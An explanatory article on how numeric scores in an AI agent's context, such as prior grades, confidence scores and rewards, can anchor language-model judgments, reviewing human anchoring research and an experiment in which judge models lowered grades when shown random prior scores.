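# Anchoring effects of numeric scores placed in an AI agent's context

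## What anchoring is and how scores reach a model

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical judgment to move towards a number seen beforehand, called the anchor, even when that number has little or no bearing on the question. Psychologists have documented the effect in people for half a century. It now also matters for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because they read many numbers that other programs produced or that they produced themselves a few steps earlier.

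Suppose a model grades written answers from 0 to 5. An answer needs 4.0 to pass, and answers that score lower go back for revision. When the model grades a revised summary, its input contains the task, the summary, the grading criteria and a short block that records this as the second attempt and gives the earlier draft's grade as "Prior score: 2.1". The new draft may be much better or hardly changed. If the model gives it 3.8 with that line in place but would have given it 4.2 without, the line has made the draft fail. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight models with a block of this form, using randomly drawn prior scores.

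### Context, agents and judge models

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) present when a model generates text. It includes instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and the history of the exchange. Metadata and grading criteria both enter the context as text, and the model can draw on any of that text when it writes its reply. Nothing in the model's design separates a line such as "Prior score: 2.1" from the material it has to judge, even if the developer meant the line only as a note for the files.

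An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools instead of giving a single answer; Anthropic describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Each pass through the loop adds material to the context, such as search results, error messages or the agent's own remarks. When the context nears its limit, developers often have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. A score easily survives this because it is only a few characters long, while the reasons behind it may take up pages. *LProp* (2026), a paper on how agents pass uncertainty from one step to the next, describes the trade-off: a bare confidence score adds little to the context but omits the alternatives that a later step would need to revise the decision, while a full description adds a lot.

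A judge model is a language model that grades or classifies the output of a model or a person. Developers use judge models to score answers, filter content and decide whether work goes forward or back for another round. If an agent has a judge inside its loop, the judge's grades become part of what the agent reads next.

### Which numbers enter a context, and why

Confidence scores often come from the agent itself. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Salesforce in which the agent accompanies every action with a confidence between 0 and 1 and a sentence or two explaining its doubts. Both stay in its context for the steps that follow, to keep the agent from treating an early mistake as fact. An agent that can still read that it was unsure at step three should be readier to check at step six. Ordinary program code also uses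 the score, making the agent reconsider before acting if it falls below a threshold, typically 0.8 or higher. This second use involves no anchoring, because anchoring can arise only where a model reads the score and then judges something, whereas the code compares two numbers and follows a fixed rule.

Keeping the scores appears to help. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between an agent's final stated confidence and its actual success rate. The gap was 0.306 for a standard agent and 0.109 for one that kept its confidence record. But the record also contained the written explanations, so the result doesn't show that the scores alone caused the improvement.

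Risk scores usually come from a separate model trained to recognise harmful content. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that reads a conversation, assigns categories such as violence or privacy violations, and gives a score from 0 to 100, with named bands such as negligible (up to 20), moderate (41 to 60) and extreme (81 and above). Platforms of differing strictness can each choose their own cut-off, and a program may apply it without any language model reading the score. Other designs show the agent the classifier's output. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) includes a template for use after a guardrail, a safety filter that checks an agent's planned actions, has rejected one. The template shows the agent its proposed action and the guardrail's feedback, then orders it to call no tools and to explain in plain text why it cannot comply. The agent therefore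 receives a verdict together with a command, and if it obeys, it is following an instruction regardless of how it judges the risk.

Rewards are numbers that rate how good an earlier answer was. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, normally uses them to change the system's internal parameters. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, put them in the context instead. After each attempt the model receives a numerical reward, and the next prompt contains all its previous answers with their rewards, so that it can improve without retraining. Answers improved as this record grew, even when the model had supplied the rewards itself. But the rewards may not have caused the improvement. When Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, flipped, randomised or removed the rewards across four benchmarks and six models,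 the improvement stayed almost the same, so a number in the context can have very little effect on a model that reads it.

The last kind of score is an earlier grade, such as the 2.1 in the opening example. A judge model produces it, sometimes the same one that will grade the next version. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that such a grade can persist as a tag on a revision, as a label that one stage of a pipeline passes to the next, or as the result of a previous round of self-evaluation. Developers put confidence scores and rewards in a context because they want the model to act on them, but an earlier grade may be there only because it was convenient for tracking, and the developer may still assume that each evaluation is independent of the last.

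### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The standard demonstration of anchoring in people comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then made their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among those who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

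Tversky and Kahneman attributed the result to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number in front of them, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. Later experimenters have proposed other explanations, but researchers still use the design. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), for example, tests language models with the same two anchors, 10 and 65.

A difference of 20 percentage points is hard to compare with a difference of, say, 300 metres in estimates of a mountain's height. In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out a way of measuring anchoring that allows such comparisons. The measure now in common use, the anchoring index, divides the difference between the answers by the difference between the anchors:

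anchoring index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the United Nations question, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did, as they would if everyone adopted the anchor as their answer. At 0.36, estimates rose by roughly a third of a point for each extra point on the wheel. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual range in experiments on people at about 0.4 to 0.6, so the effect in the United Nations question, the most famous case, is fairly mild.

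Researchers compute the index in slightly different ways, which affects what a reported value means. Huang and colleagues take its absolute value because some models moved away from the anchor on a few questions. Random variation alone will make an average of absolute values positive, so a small positive figure is weak evidence of anchoring. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, keeps the sign and uses the logarithms of answers and anchors, which makes the index depend on ratios. This suits a test whose questions involve quantities ranging from dozens to millions.

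### Irrelevant and informative anchors

The wheel of fortune is an irrelevant anchor because its number carries no information about the question. Huang and colleagues give language models the same kind of anchor when they mention that a slot machine stopped on 114 before asking about the weight of a pelican. An informative anchor is a number presented as coming from a source with relevant information, such as a reference work, an experienced colleague or an earlier grader.

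*Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000), a review of the research on people, gives two reasons for preferring irrelevant anchors in experiments. If a person agrees that a number has no bearing on the question and it still moves their answer, nobody can defend the movement as a sensible use of information. An obviously random number also weakens the more ordinary explanation that participants assume the experimenter would not have mentioned a number unless it mattered. Neither point holds for an informative anchor. A good judge should move somewhat towards a reliable source, and the open question is how much.

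Jhang tests this distinction in a single experiment. For each factual question, such as a length or a count, the model receives one number that is the true value multiplied by 1.5 and another that is the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and the other to a reliable reference source. Since both versions use the same numbers, any difference between their anchoring indices must come from the description of the source. Jhang notes that a low index is ambiguous, because a model that already knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore both numbers.

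The prior score in the opening example fits neither category neatly. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their scores at random, so they carried no information about the answers under review. The judge models could not detect this, because the prompt presented each score as a genuine earlier grade. Moving towards the score was an error given how the experimenters had chosen it, but possibly a reasonable inference from the prompt. Much of the disagreement over how to interpret anchoring in AI systems comes from cases like this one.

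### Presence effect and slope

A score in the context can change a judgment in two ways that the anchoring index does not separate. The presence effect is the change in a judgment when a score is added to the context. The slope is how much the judgment changes as the value of the score changes. With two anchors, the anchoring index is a slope, because it compares judgments made with a high anchor to those made with a low anchor and does not use judgments made without one.

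Either the presence effect or the slope can be zero when the other is not, as two invented examples show. Suppose a judge model gives an answer 4.4 when it sees no prior score, and 4.0 when it sees a prior score of either 1.0 or 3.0. The presence effect is −0.4 and the slope is zero. An experimenter who compared only the two anchored conditions would compute an anchoring index of 0 and wrongly conclude that the score made no difference. Now suppose another judge gives 3.5 with no prior score, 3.1 after a 1.0 and 3.9 after a 3.0. The slope is 0.8 ÷ 2.0 = 0.4, but the average presence effect is zero because the individual effects, −0.4 and +0.4, cancel out. Kapetanovic and colleagues found something close to the first pattern in one probe of the model GPT-4.1.

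A slope shows that the model responds to the value of the number. A presence effect without a slope suggests that the model responds to something else that came with the number, perhaps the news that an earlier grader had looked at the work and sent it back.

To measure a presence effect, an experiment needs an otherwise identical condition with no score, which is hard to arrange. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents that give their confidence in response to the same prompt, only one of which keeps its past answers in context. Those answers include written explanations as well as scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scores. For studies of people, *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* gives a one-sided index that includes a no-anchor condition. The index is the anchored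 group's median minus the median of a control group that saw no anchor, divided by the anchor minus the control median. The study had no control-group estimates, so it used the prevalence reported by a national food safety centre in place of the control median. If an unanchored group had answered 30% to the United Nations question (an invented figure), the index would be (25 − 30) ÷ (10 − 30) = 0.25 for the low anchor and (45 − 30) ÷ (65 − 30), or about 0.43, for the high anchor. The high anchor would then have had a stronger effect than the low one, a difference that the overall figure of 0.36 does not show.

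### Three views of what the number does

Neither measure shows how the change happens. Chapman and Johnson distinguish three points at which an anchor might act in people: when a person retrieves information about the question, combines it into a judgment, or expresses that judgment as a figure on a scale. There are three competing views for language models. The first is that the number distorts the judgment, shifting the answer further than the available information about the number justifies. The second is that the model uses the number as evidence, as a careful grader would use a colleague's mark. The third is that the model copies the number or follows it as if it were an instruction, with little or no assessment of its own.

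## What experiments on people have established

Experiments leave little doubt that people's judgments shift toward numbers they have been shown. The size of the shift varies a great deal with the kind of number, and psychologists still disagree about its cause.

### How large the effect is

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten) pooled 2,601 effect sizes from earlier experiments, including 1,280 from comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of answers within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. If answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means the average person who saw the high anchor gave a higher answer than about 80% of those who saw the low one.

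A large g doesn't necessarily mean a large anchoring index, because g depends on how much people's answers vary and the index depends on how far apart the anchors are. Suppose answers to the United Nations question had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an invented figure). A g of 0.825 would then mean a difference of about 21 points, close to the 20 that Tversky and Kahneman observed, and an index of about 0.38. If the standard deviation were only 10 points, the same g would mean a difference of about 8 points and an index of 0.15.

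Results also vary widely between experiments. Schley and Weingarten attribute about 94% of this variation to real differences between the experiments and the rest to sampling error. The average of 0.825 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular experiment.

Experiments that find an effect are easier to publish than those that find nothing, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Schley and Weingarten describe this publication bias as extensive in the anchoring literature, but conclude that the effect is still large after correcting for it. An earlier version of their paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also found a large effect but described the corrections as making only a small difference, which seems at odds with extensive bias. In the smaller literature on legal decisions, a similar correction reduces the effect by about a third.

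### Where the effect shrinks

Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, in several situations. One is incidental anchoring, in which people see a number, such as the one on a player's shirt in a photograph, without having to compare it with anything. Effects were also weaker when the anchor was a random number or measured a different quantity from the one being estimated (a weight before a question about height, for example). Payment for accuracy, attempts at debiasing, and whether people learned that the true value was above or below the anchor also made a difference.

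These comparisons are weak evidence about causes because the experiments differed in many other ways. *50 Years of Anchoring* therefore added a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* now reports that experiment separately. Debiasing again reduced the effect, and so did making the anchor less informative about the answer. Extreme anchors increased it, as did occupying people's minds with something else (cognitive load). Payment for accuracy made little or no difference, as Tversky and Kahneman had also found, so the lower average in earlier experiments with payment may have had some other cause. A page break between the anchor and the estimate also had little or no effect, so a number doesn't have to be right next to the question to influence the answer.

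Incidental anchors have fared worst in replications. The extreme case is subliminal anchoring, in which a number appears on a screen too briefly for people to notice it. In its atlas of psychology replications, the open-science group FORRT lists two close, preregistered replications by Röseler and others under *Subliminal anchoring*. Both were designed to detect even small effects, and neither found any anchoring. An anchor apparently has to enter a person's thinking about the question, and being in view may not be enough.

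### Four accounts of the cause

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, and later work describes that adjustment step by step. A person first asks whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it isn't, they move away from it in steps and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Because plausible values form a range, they stop at the edge nearest the anchor. Someone who believes that the Rio Grande is between 1,500 and 2,500 miles long would come down to 2,500 from an anchor of 5,000, but go up to 1,500 from an anchor of 500.

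The insufficient adjustment account has trouble explaining why anchors that are plausible from the start affect people. Englich (2006) notes in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring in the courtroom, that such anchors have an effect even though nothing about them prompts an adjustment. The account also implies that people with less time should end up closer to the anchor, because they have taken fewer steps away from it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four preregistered experiments with 898 people.

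Time pressure did not detectably strengthen anchoring in two experiments. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that gave either twice or half the true length. Those given the high hint answered about 1,570 km higher on average than those given the low one. A time limit cut the median duration of the task from 266 to 124 seconds, but the anchoring effect was 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference well within chance. In the second, 368 people answered questions that Jacowitz and Kahneman had used, such as the height of the tallest redwood. Time pressure cut the average response time from about 10 seconds to 4. Anchoring was strong in both groups and no stronger in the group under time pressure.

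The other two experiments changed how people answered. When 290 participants marked distances between cities on a line instead of typing a number, their estimates moved away from the anchor, falling by about 56 km when the anchor rose by 100 km. When 60 participants chose between two possible counts of a letter in a grid, the anchor had no detectable effect, though the sample was smaller than planned. Time pressure had no detectable effect in either experiment. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

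Röseler and colleagues conclude that people do not move steadily in one direction away from an anchor, but still consider adjustment the most promising idea, provided that people can move back and forth before they settle. One could still defend the older version by supposing that people adjust faster when hurried, or that the whole process takes less than a second. Evidence on mental effort is also mixed. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that cognitive load strengthens anchoring, as an adjustment account predicts. But FORRT's entry on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists one failed and one mixed replication of experiments in which effort and warnings had seemed to matter. The failed replication found evidence that a warning does not change how far people adjust from anchors they have thought of themselves.

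Selective accessibility explains anchoring by the facts that an anchor brings to mind. A person asked whether the Rio Grande is longer or shorter than 5,000 miles briefly considers that it might be 5,000 miles long and recalls facts that fit, such as the number of states it passes. They reject the figure, but those facts are still fresh when they make their own estimate, so the estimate comes out too high. This account implies that the anchor changes what people believe about the river, at least for a moment. It also implies that an anchor should have no effect if it only brings to mind facts that the person would have recalled anyway. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reported evidence for this.

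Later tests have counted against the selective accessibility account. FORRT's entry on *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, one of the experiments behind the account, lists one replication, by Harris and others in 2019, which failed. Röseler and colleagues regard the account as falsified, citing Harris and a 2021 paper by Bahník, who had supported the account five years earlier. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also finds that its results fit selective accessibility less well than adjustment.

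According to Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory, anchoring occurs when a person turns an impression into a number. After someone has thought about 5,000 miles, 2,000 miles seems short, so they need a larger figure to express their impression that the Rio Grande is fairly long. Their belief about the river hasn't changed. If the theory is right, an anchor should affect only answers on its own scale, so a number of miles should not alter an estimate of how many days it takes to sail down the river.

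Research on damages claims partly tests these accounts, because the claim is an amount of money and jurors also make judgments that are not about money. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein in which a larger claim raised the award without changing how severe people thought the harm was. That fits scale distortion. But Englich, reviewing the same experiment, notes that a larger claim also made people think the defendant was more likely to have caused the injury. The response scale alone can't easily explain why a dollar amount would change a judgment of probability. People could still have been making a reasonable inference, if they assumed that plaintiffs with strong cases ask for more. In that case, the result would be little evidence for or against any of these accounts.

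The last account, by Lieder and colleagues, keeps the idea of adjustment but treats stopping early as a rational use of limited time, so it is called resource-rational. Each further step improves the estimate on average but takes effort, so a person should stop when the next improvement is worth less than the effort. This leaves a bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose the anchor is 40 points from the best answer, each step halves the remaining error, and the effort of a step is as bad as 3 points of error. Error and effort then add up to 23 points after one step, 16 after two, 14 after three and 14.5 after four, so it is best to stop after three steps, with an error of 5 points. If the effort of each step were as bad as 8 points of error, it would be best to stop after two, with an error of 10. Individual steps can go in either direction, so the account does not depend on the steady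 movement that Röseler and colleagues failed to find.

The theory predicts more anchoring when people lose more by taking time, and less when they lose more by being wrong. According to Röseler and colleagues, Lieder's own experiments confirmed the prediction about time, but departed so far from the usual design that it is unclear whether they measured anchoring at all. The four null results on time pressure are only weak evidence against the theory, because those experiments imposed deadlines and offered no reward for accuracy, so they did not set what people lost by taking time or being wrong. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found a small or absent effect of payment, which is a bigger problem for the theory because payment directly increases what people lose by being wrong.

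None of the four accounts explains all the results, so the human research provides no agreed mechanism to look for inside a language model. It still gives good reason to expect anchoring in these models under some conditions.

### Are some people more prone to anchoring?

Some accounts of anchoring imply that some people are consistently more susceptible than others. If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting away from the anchor too soon, those who habitually stop early should be more affected on every question. Researchers have reported many links between susceptibility and intelligence, personality and other traits, but these findings contradict each other.

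Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, found that how close a person stayed to the anchor on one question only weakly predicted how close they stayed on others. They collected 41 studies with 9,825 participants, each of whom had answered at least two anchoring questions. The average correlation between questions was 0.126, and only 33 of the 146 correlations they calculated were above 0.3, the level they treat as desirable. By the standard formula for reliability, a test with six such questions, the median number in their collection, would have a reliability of about 0.46, while researchers commonly ask for at least 0.7.

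A few studies did produce consistent scores, but the reasons for that consistency make the scores hard to interpret. In the study with the highest correlation, 0.933, participants saw a single anchor and then stated how much they would pay for each of three hotels. People who are generally willing to pay more will give higher figures for all three, regardless of how the anchor affects them.

Advice-taking experiments are an exception. Participants make an estimate, receive someone else's and then revise their own. How far each participant moves towards the advice is fairly consistent from one question to the next. But this measures how much weight people give to an outside opinion relative to their own. Röseler, Weber and colleagues excluded such experiments because the participant's first estimate may act as a second anchor.

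Anchoring can be strong on average even when a person's score on a handful of questions poorly predicts how they will respond to the next one. An organisation therefore could not use such a test to pick reviewers who resist anchors. The result also fits scale distortion better than accounts in which stable personal traits determine the effect, although noisy questions could hide real differences between people.

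### Sentencing demands and dice

Few people know the answers to general-knowledge questions, and answering them has no consequences, so anchoring might disappear when trained professionals make decisions in their own field. German researchers tested this by asking judges, prosecutors and junior lawyers to read realistic case files and decide on a sentence.

*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment with judges who averaged more than 15 years of experience. The sentencing demand came from a computer science student in the role of the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered one of 12 months, an anchoring index of about 0.35, which is close to the figure for the wheel of fortune experiment. The student had no legal expertise, but the judges might still have treated the demand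 as a hint about what was reasonable.

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested whether a sentencing demand would influence legal professionals even when they believed it was random. The case concerned a woman caught shoplifting from a supermarket for the twelfth time. In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience received a demand of either three or nine months on probation and were told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. In another, junior lawyers threw dice to produce the demand and wrote it on their own questionnaires. The experimenters had loaded the dice to give three or nine months. Participants then said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and passed sentence. The higher demand led to longer sentences in both experiments, although 79% of those who threw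 the dice said it was irrelevant to their decision.

Bystranowski and colleagues report the sample sizes and give the effects as Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the small-sample correction. The effect was 0.71 among 39 people who were told that the demand was random, and 0.80 among 52 who threw dice. In a third experiment, with 42 people, the number came from a journalist's question and the effect was 0.83. How the number arose seems to have made little difference, but the groups were too small to establish that. The confidence interval for the dice experiment, converted to Cohen's d, runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.4. No one appears to have published a direct replication of the dice experiment, which is a serious gap given how often people cite it.

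A meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues covers 29 studies of numerical legal decisions, such as prison terms and damages, with 2,177 legal professionals (244 of them law students) and 6,372 laypeople. The researchers analysed comparisons with an unanchored control group separately from comparisons between a high and a low anchor.

| Cohen's d | Anchor vs no anchor | High vs low anchor |
|---|---|---|
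| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| After correction for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant anchor | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Potentially relevant anchor | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant anchor | 0.59 | 0.65 (two results only) |

The correction estimates how many small studies with weak results are missing and fills them in. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such methods work poorly when true effects differ between studies, as they do here, so the corrected figures are rough. Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople in both kinds of comparison, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so expertise seems to offer little protection. Englich adds that experienced judges felt more certain of their sentences than junior lawyers did, although the anchor had influenced both groups equally.

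Relevance had a weaker effect than one might expect. Irrelevant anchors were numbers with no legitimate role in the decision, such as an award on a television court show or a sentence length shouted by a heckler. Potentially relevant anchors were claims by one of the parties. These produced larger effects, but again the differences could be due to chance. Glöckner and Englich compared the two conditions directly in an experiment included in the meta-analysis. The difference between high and low anchors had an effect size of 0.74 when the anchor was irrelevant and 1.49 when it was relevant. Each figure is based on 44 people and the confidence intervals overlap, so the result only hints that a believable source strengthens anchoring.

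The work on incidental anchors leaves open whether people anchor on a number they aren't asked to compare with anything. The legal studies indicate that they can, at least when the number concerns the decision in front of them. Many of these experiments leave out the higher-or-lower question of the classic design and just include the number in the case materials. Compared with a control group, the effect was 0.58 without the comparison question and 0.59 with it. Between high and low anchors, it was 0.78 without the question and 1.06 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

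### Anchors and prices

Anchoring is less dependable when people state what something is worth to them. In a well-known experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, a random number affected how much participants would pay for ordinary goods. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* notes that few published studies have documented this effect for consumer products, whereas a large replication project repeated the classic experiments on factual questions in 36 samples.

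Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure of Ariely and colleagues and found only very weak anchoring for market goods. They found none with simple lotteries, as Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects*. This is possibly because people can consult their own preferences when they price a familiar object, but have little besides the anchor when they answer a factual question about an unfamiliar river. That explanation would fit the finding that people who feel they know more about a topic anchor less. It fits the judges less well, since they knew a great deal about sentencing, though the law gave them a range of acceptable sentences and no single correct one.

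### The wheel of fortune or the prosecutor's demand

A line such as "Prior score: 2.1" in a judge model's context is more like a prosecutor's demand than the number from the wheel of fortune. The score rates the same work the model has to grade, or an earlier draft of it, on the same scale. Its label also implies that someone or something assessed the work, whereas the wheel's number was openly random.

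The experiment with the computer science student is the closest human counterpart to the one by Kapetanovic and colleagues. In both, the experimenters chose the number without regard to the merits of the case and presented it as someone's assessment. A prompt like this lacks most of the conditions that weaken anchoring in people, since the score is neither openly random nor a measure of something else. The prompt may not ask for a comparison with the score, but the legal experiments suggest that people anchor even when they aren't asked to compare. If models responded as people do, a labelled score would have a substantial effect.

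The resemblance also makes such an effect harder to judge, because some movement towards a prosecutor's demand may be reasonable. The dice experiment suggests that part of the effect remains even when people know the number is worthless. Measuring that part of a labelled score's effect requires a design like Jhang's, which attributes the same number to different sources.

Other numbers in an agent's context, such as a ticket number, a file size or a count of tokens used, are more like incidental anchors. Experiments on people give little reason to expect these to affect the model's judgment, even when they appear next to the material it is judging.

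## The view that a score distorts the judgment

On the view that scores distort judgment, a judge model that reads "Prior score: 2.1" gives a grade too close to 2.1. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, who had models grade the same texts with and without such a line.

### The prior-score experiment

The researchers set 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which did not serve as a judge, wrote one answer to each. They asked it for "competent but not exceptional" work, which would normally earn between 3 and 5 out of 5, and replaced any answer that was uniformly excellent or poor. They then kept the 20 answers fixed, so any difference in the grades for the same answer had to come from the rest of the prompt or from chance.

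Each judge graded every answer in three conditions. The first prompt contained only the task, the answer and the grading criteria. The second added a notice that the answer was a revision. The third also included an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. Every prior score was below the pass mark of 4.0, as it would be in a workflow where only failing answers are revised.

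Eight models served as judges. Each made 100 calls for every task under every condition at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable grade. Averaging 100 calls about one text gives a precise result for that text but can't show whether the result holds for other texts, so Kapetanovic and colleagues based their confidence intervals on how much the effect varied between the 20 tasks.

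The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge model | Change in grade | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
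| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower grades, although the change was tiny for two of them. Claude's wide interval means its reaction varied greatly from task to task. The two increases in pass rate are small enough to be due to chance. How many answers fail depends on how many grades were already close to 4.0, which is why Gemma's pass rate fell further than Llama-3.2-3B's even though its grades moved much less.

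Model size does not predict the effect within the Llama family, where the smallest model's judgments shifted most and the middle one's did not shift at all. Temperature made no clear difference either. All eight models are old by late-2026 standards, so newer judges may react more or less strongly.

The type of task mattered more. Averaged over the models, grades fell by about 0.3 in creative writing, factual questions and summarisation, but by only 0.05 in code review, where the effect also varied most between models.

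A ceiling on the scale can't fully explain the fall in grades. If many grades were close to 5 to begin with, almost any disturbance would have lowered them, so Kapetanovic and colleagues looked separately at the 60 combinations of model and task whose average grade without metadata was at least 3.0 but below 4.5. Grades fell in 50 of these, and the average change across all 60 was −0.23.

### Does the value of the score matter?

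If a number pulls a grade towards itself, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the grade more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one creative writing task, which they chose because the effect there was strong. GPT-4.1 writes a grade one token at a time, and its developer's API reports the probability of each possible next token, so the researchers could see how close the model had come to writing a different digit.

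Without metadata, the model assigned a probability of 0.93 to starting the grade with a 5 and 0.07 to starting it with a 4. With the full metadata block, the probability of a 4 was almost exactly 1, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36. The revision notice alone lowered it to 4.80, a drop nearly a third as large.

On this task, the metadata's effect looked more all-or-nothing than gradual. But the first digit of a grade can miss smaller changes, such as a move from 4.2 to 4.6. The pattern was also much weaker elsewhere. Llama-3.2-3B showed a small version of it, and the two larger Llama models hardly reacted to the metadata, so their results are not evidence about what triggers a reaction.

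GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summary about relativity, the task on which Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they told the model to analyse the answer step by step, criterion by criterion, before grading it. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They ran each version of the prompt 100 times without metadata and 100 times with each of the prior scores 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

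| Instruction | Grade without metadata | Grade with metadata | Presence effect | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With no added instruction, each extra point of prior score raised the grade by 0.27 points. The four prior scores average 2.475. If GPT-4.1 gave the prior score a weight of 0.27 and its own unanchored grade of 4.25 a weight of 0.73, its grades would average 0.73 × 4.25 + 0.27 × 2.475, or about 3.77. The actual average was 3.82, so a pull towards the prior score is enough to explain the whole presence effect for this prompt.

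The same calculation fails for the other two prompts. Under step-by-step analysis, it predicts an average of 3.45, but the actual average was 3.83. Under the warning, the slope of zero gives the prior score no weight, so the calculation predicts no change, yet the grade fell by almost half a point. A test that compared only prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 would have missed this fall. The fall must have come from the presence of the metadata, which could mean the revision notice, the attempt number or the fact of a failing grade. The trial had no condition with the notice alone, so it can't separate these.

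The warning's effect is hard to judge because it also raised the grade without metadata, from 4.25 to 4.50. With metadata, the warned judge's average grade was back above the pass mark and only about 0.2 points below the plain prompt's grade without metadata. Whether that is an improvement depends on what grade the summary deserved, which nobody had established. Step-by-step analysis made the metadata's effect stronger on this task and added 18% to the tokens per call, compared with 6% for the warning.

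### Errors in a task with known answers

The 20 texts had no correct grades, so there was no way to tell whether a changed grade was less accurate than the first. Kapetanovic and colleagues, who work for the messaging company Infobip, therefore ran a further test on 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns. A person had labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 of the items correctly and 222 incorrectly.

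GPT-4.1 first reviewed the 222 errors. Without metadata, it corrected 48 of them (21.6%). Telling it that the item was a resubmission made almost no difference (23.0%), but when the metadata included the classifier's wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected only 25 (11.3%).

For the 219 items the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these items fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 items it had labelled correctly without metadata, it now gave 17 (10.2%) the wrong label supplied in the prompt. A real classifier's mistakes tend to be more plausible than random labels, so the rate might be higher with genuine errors.

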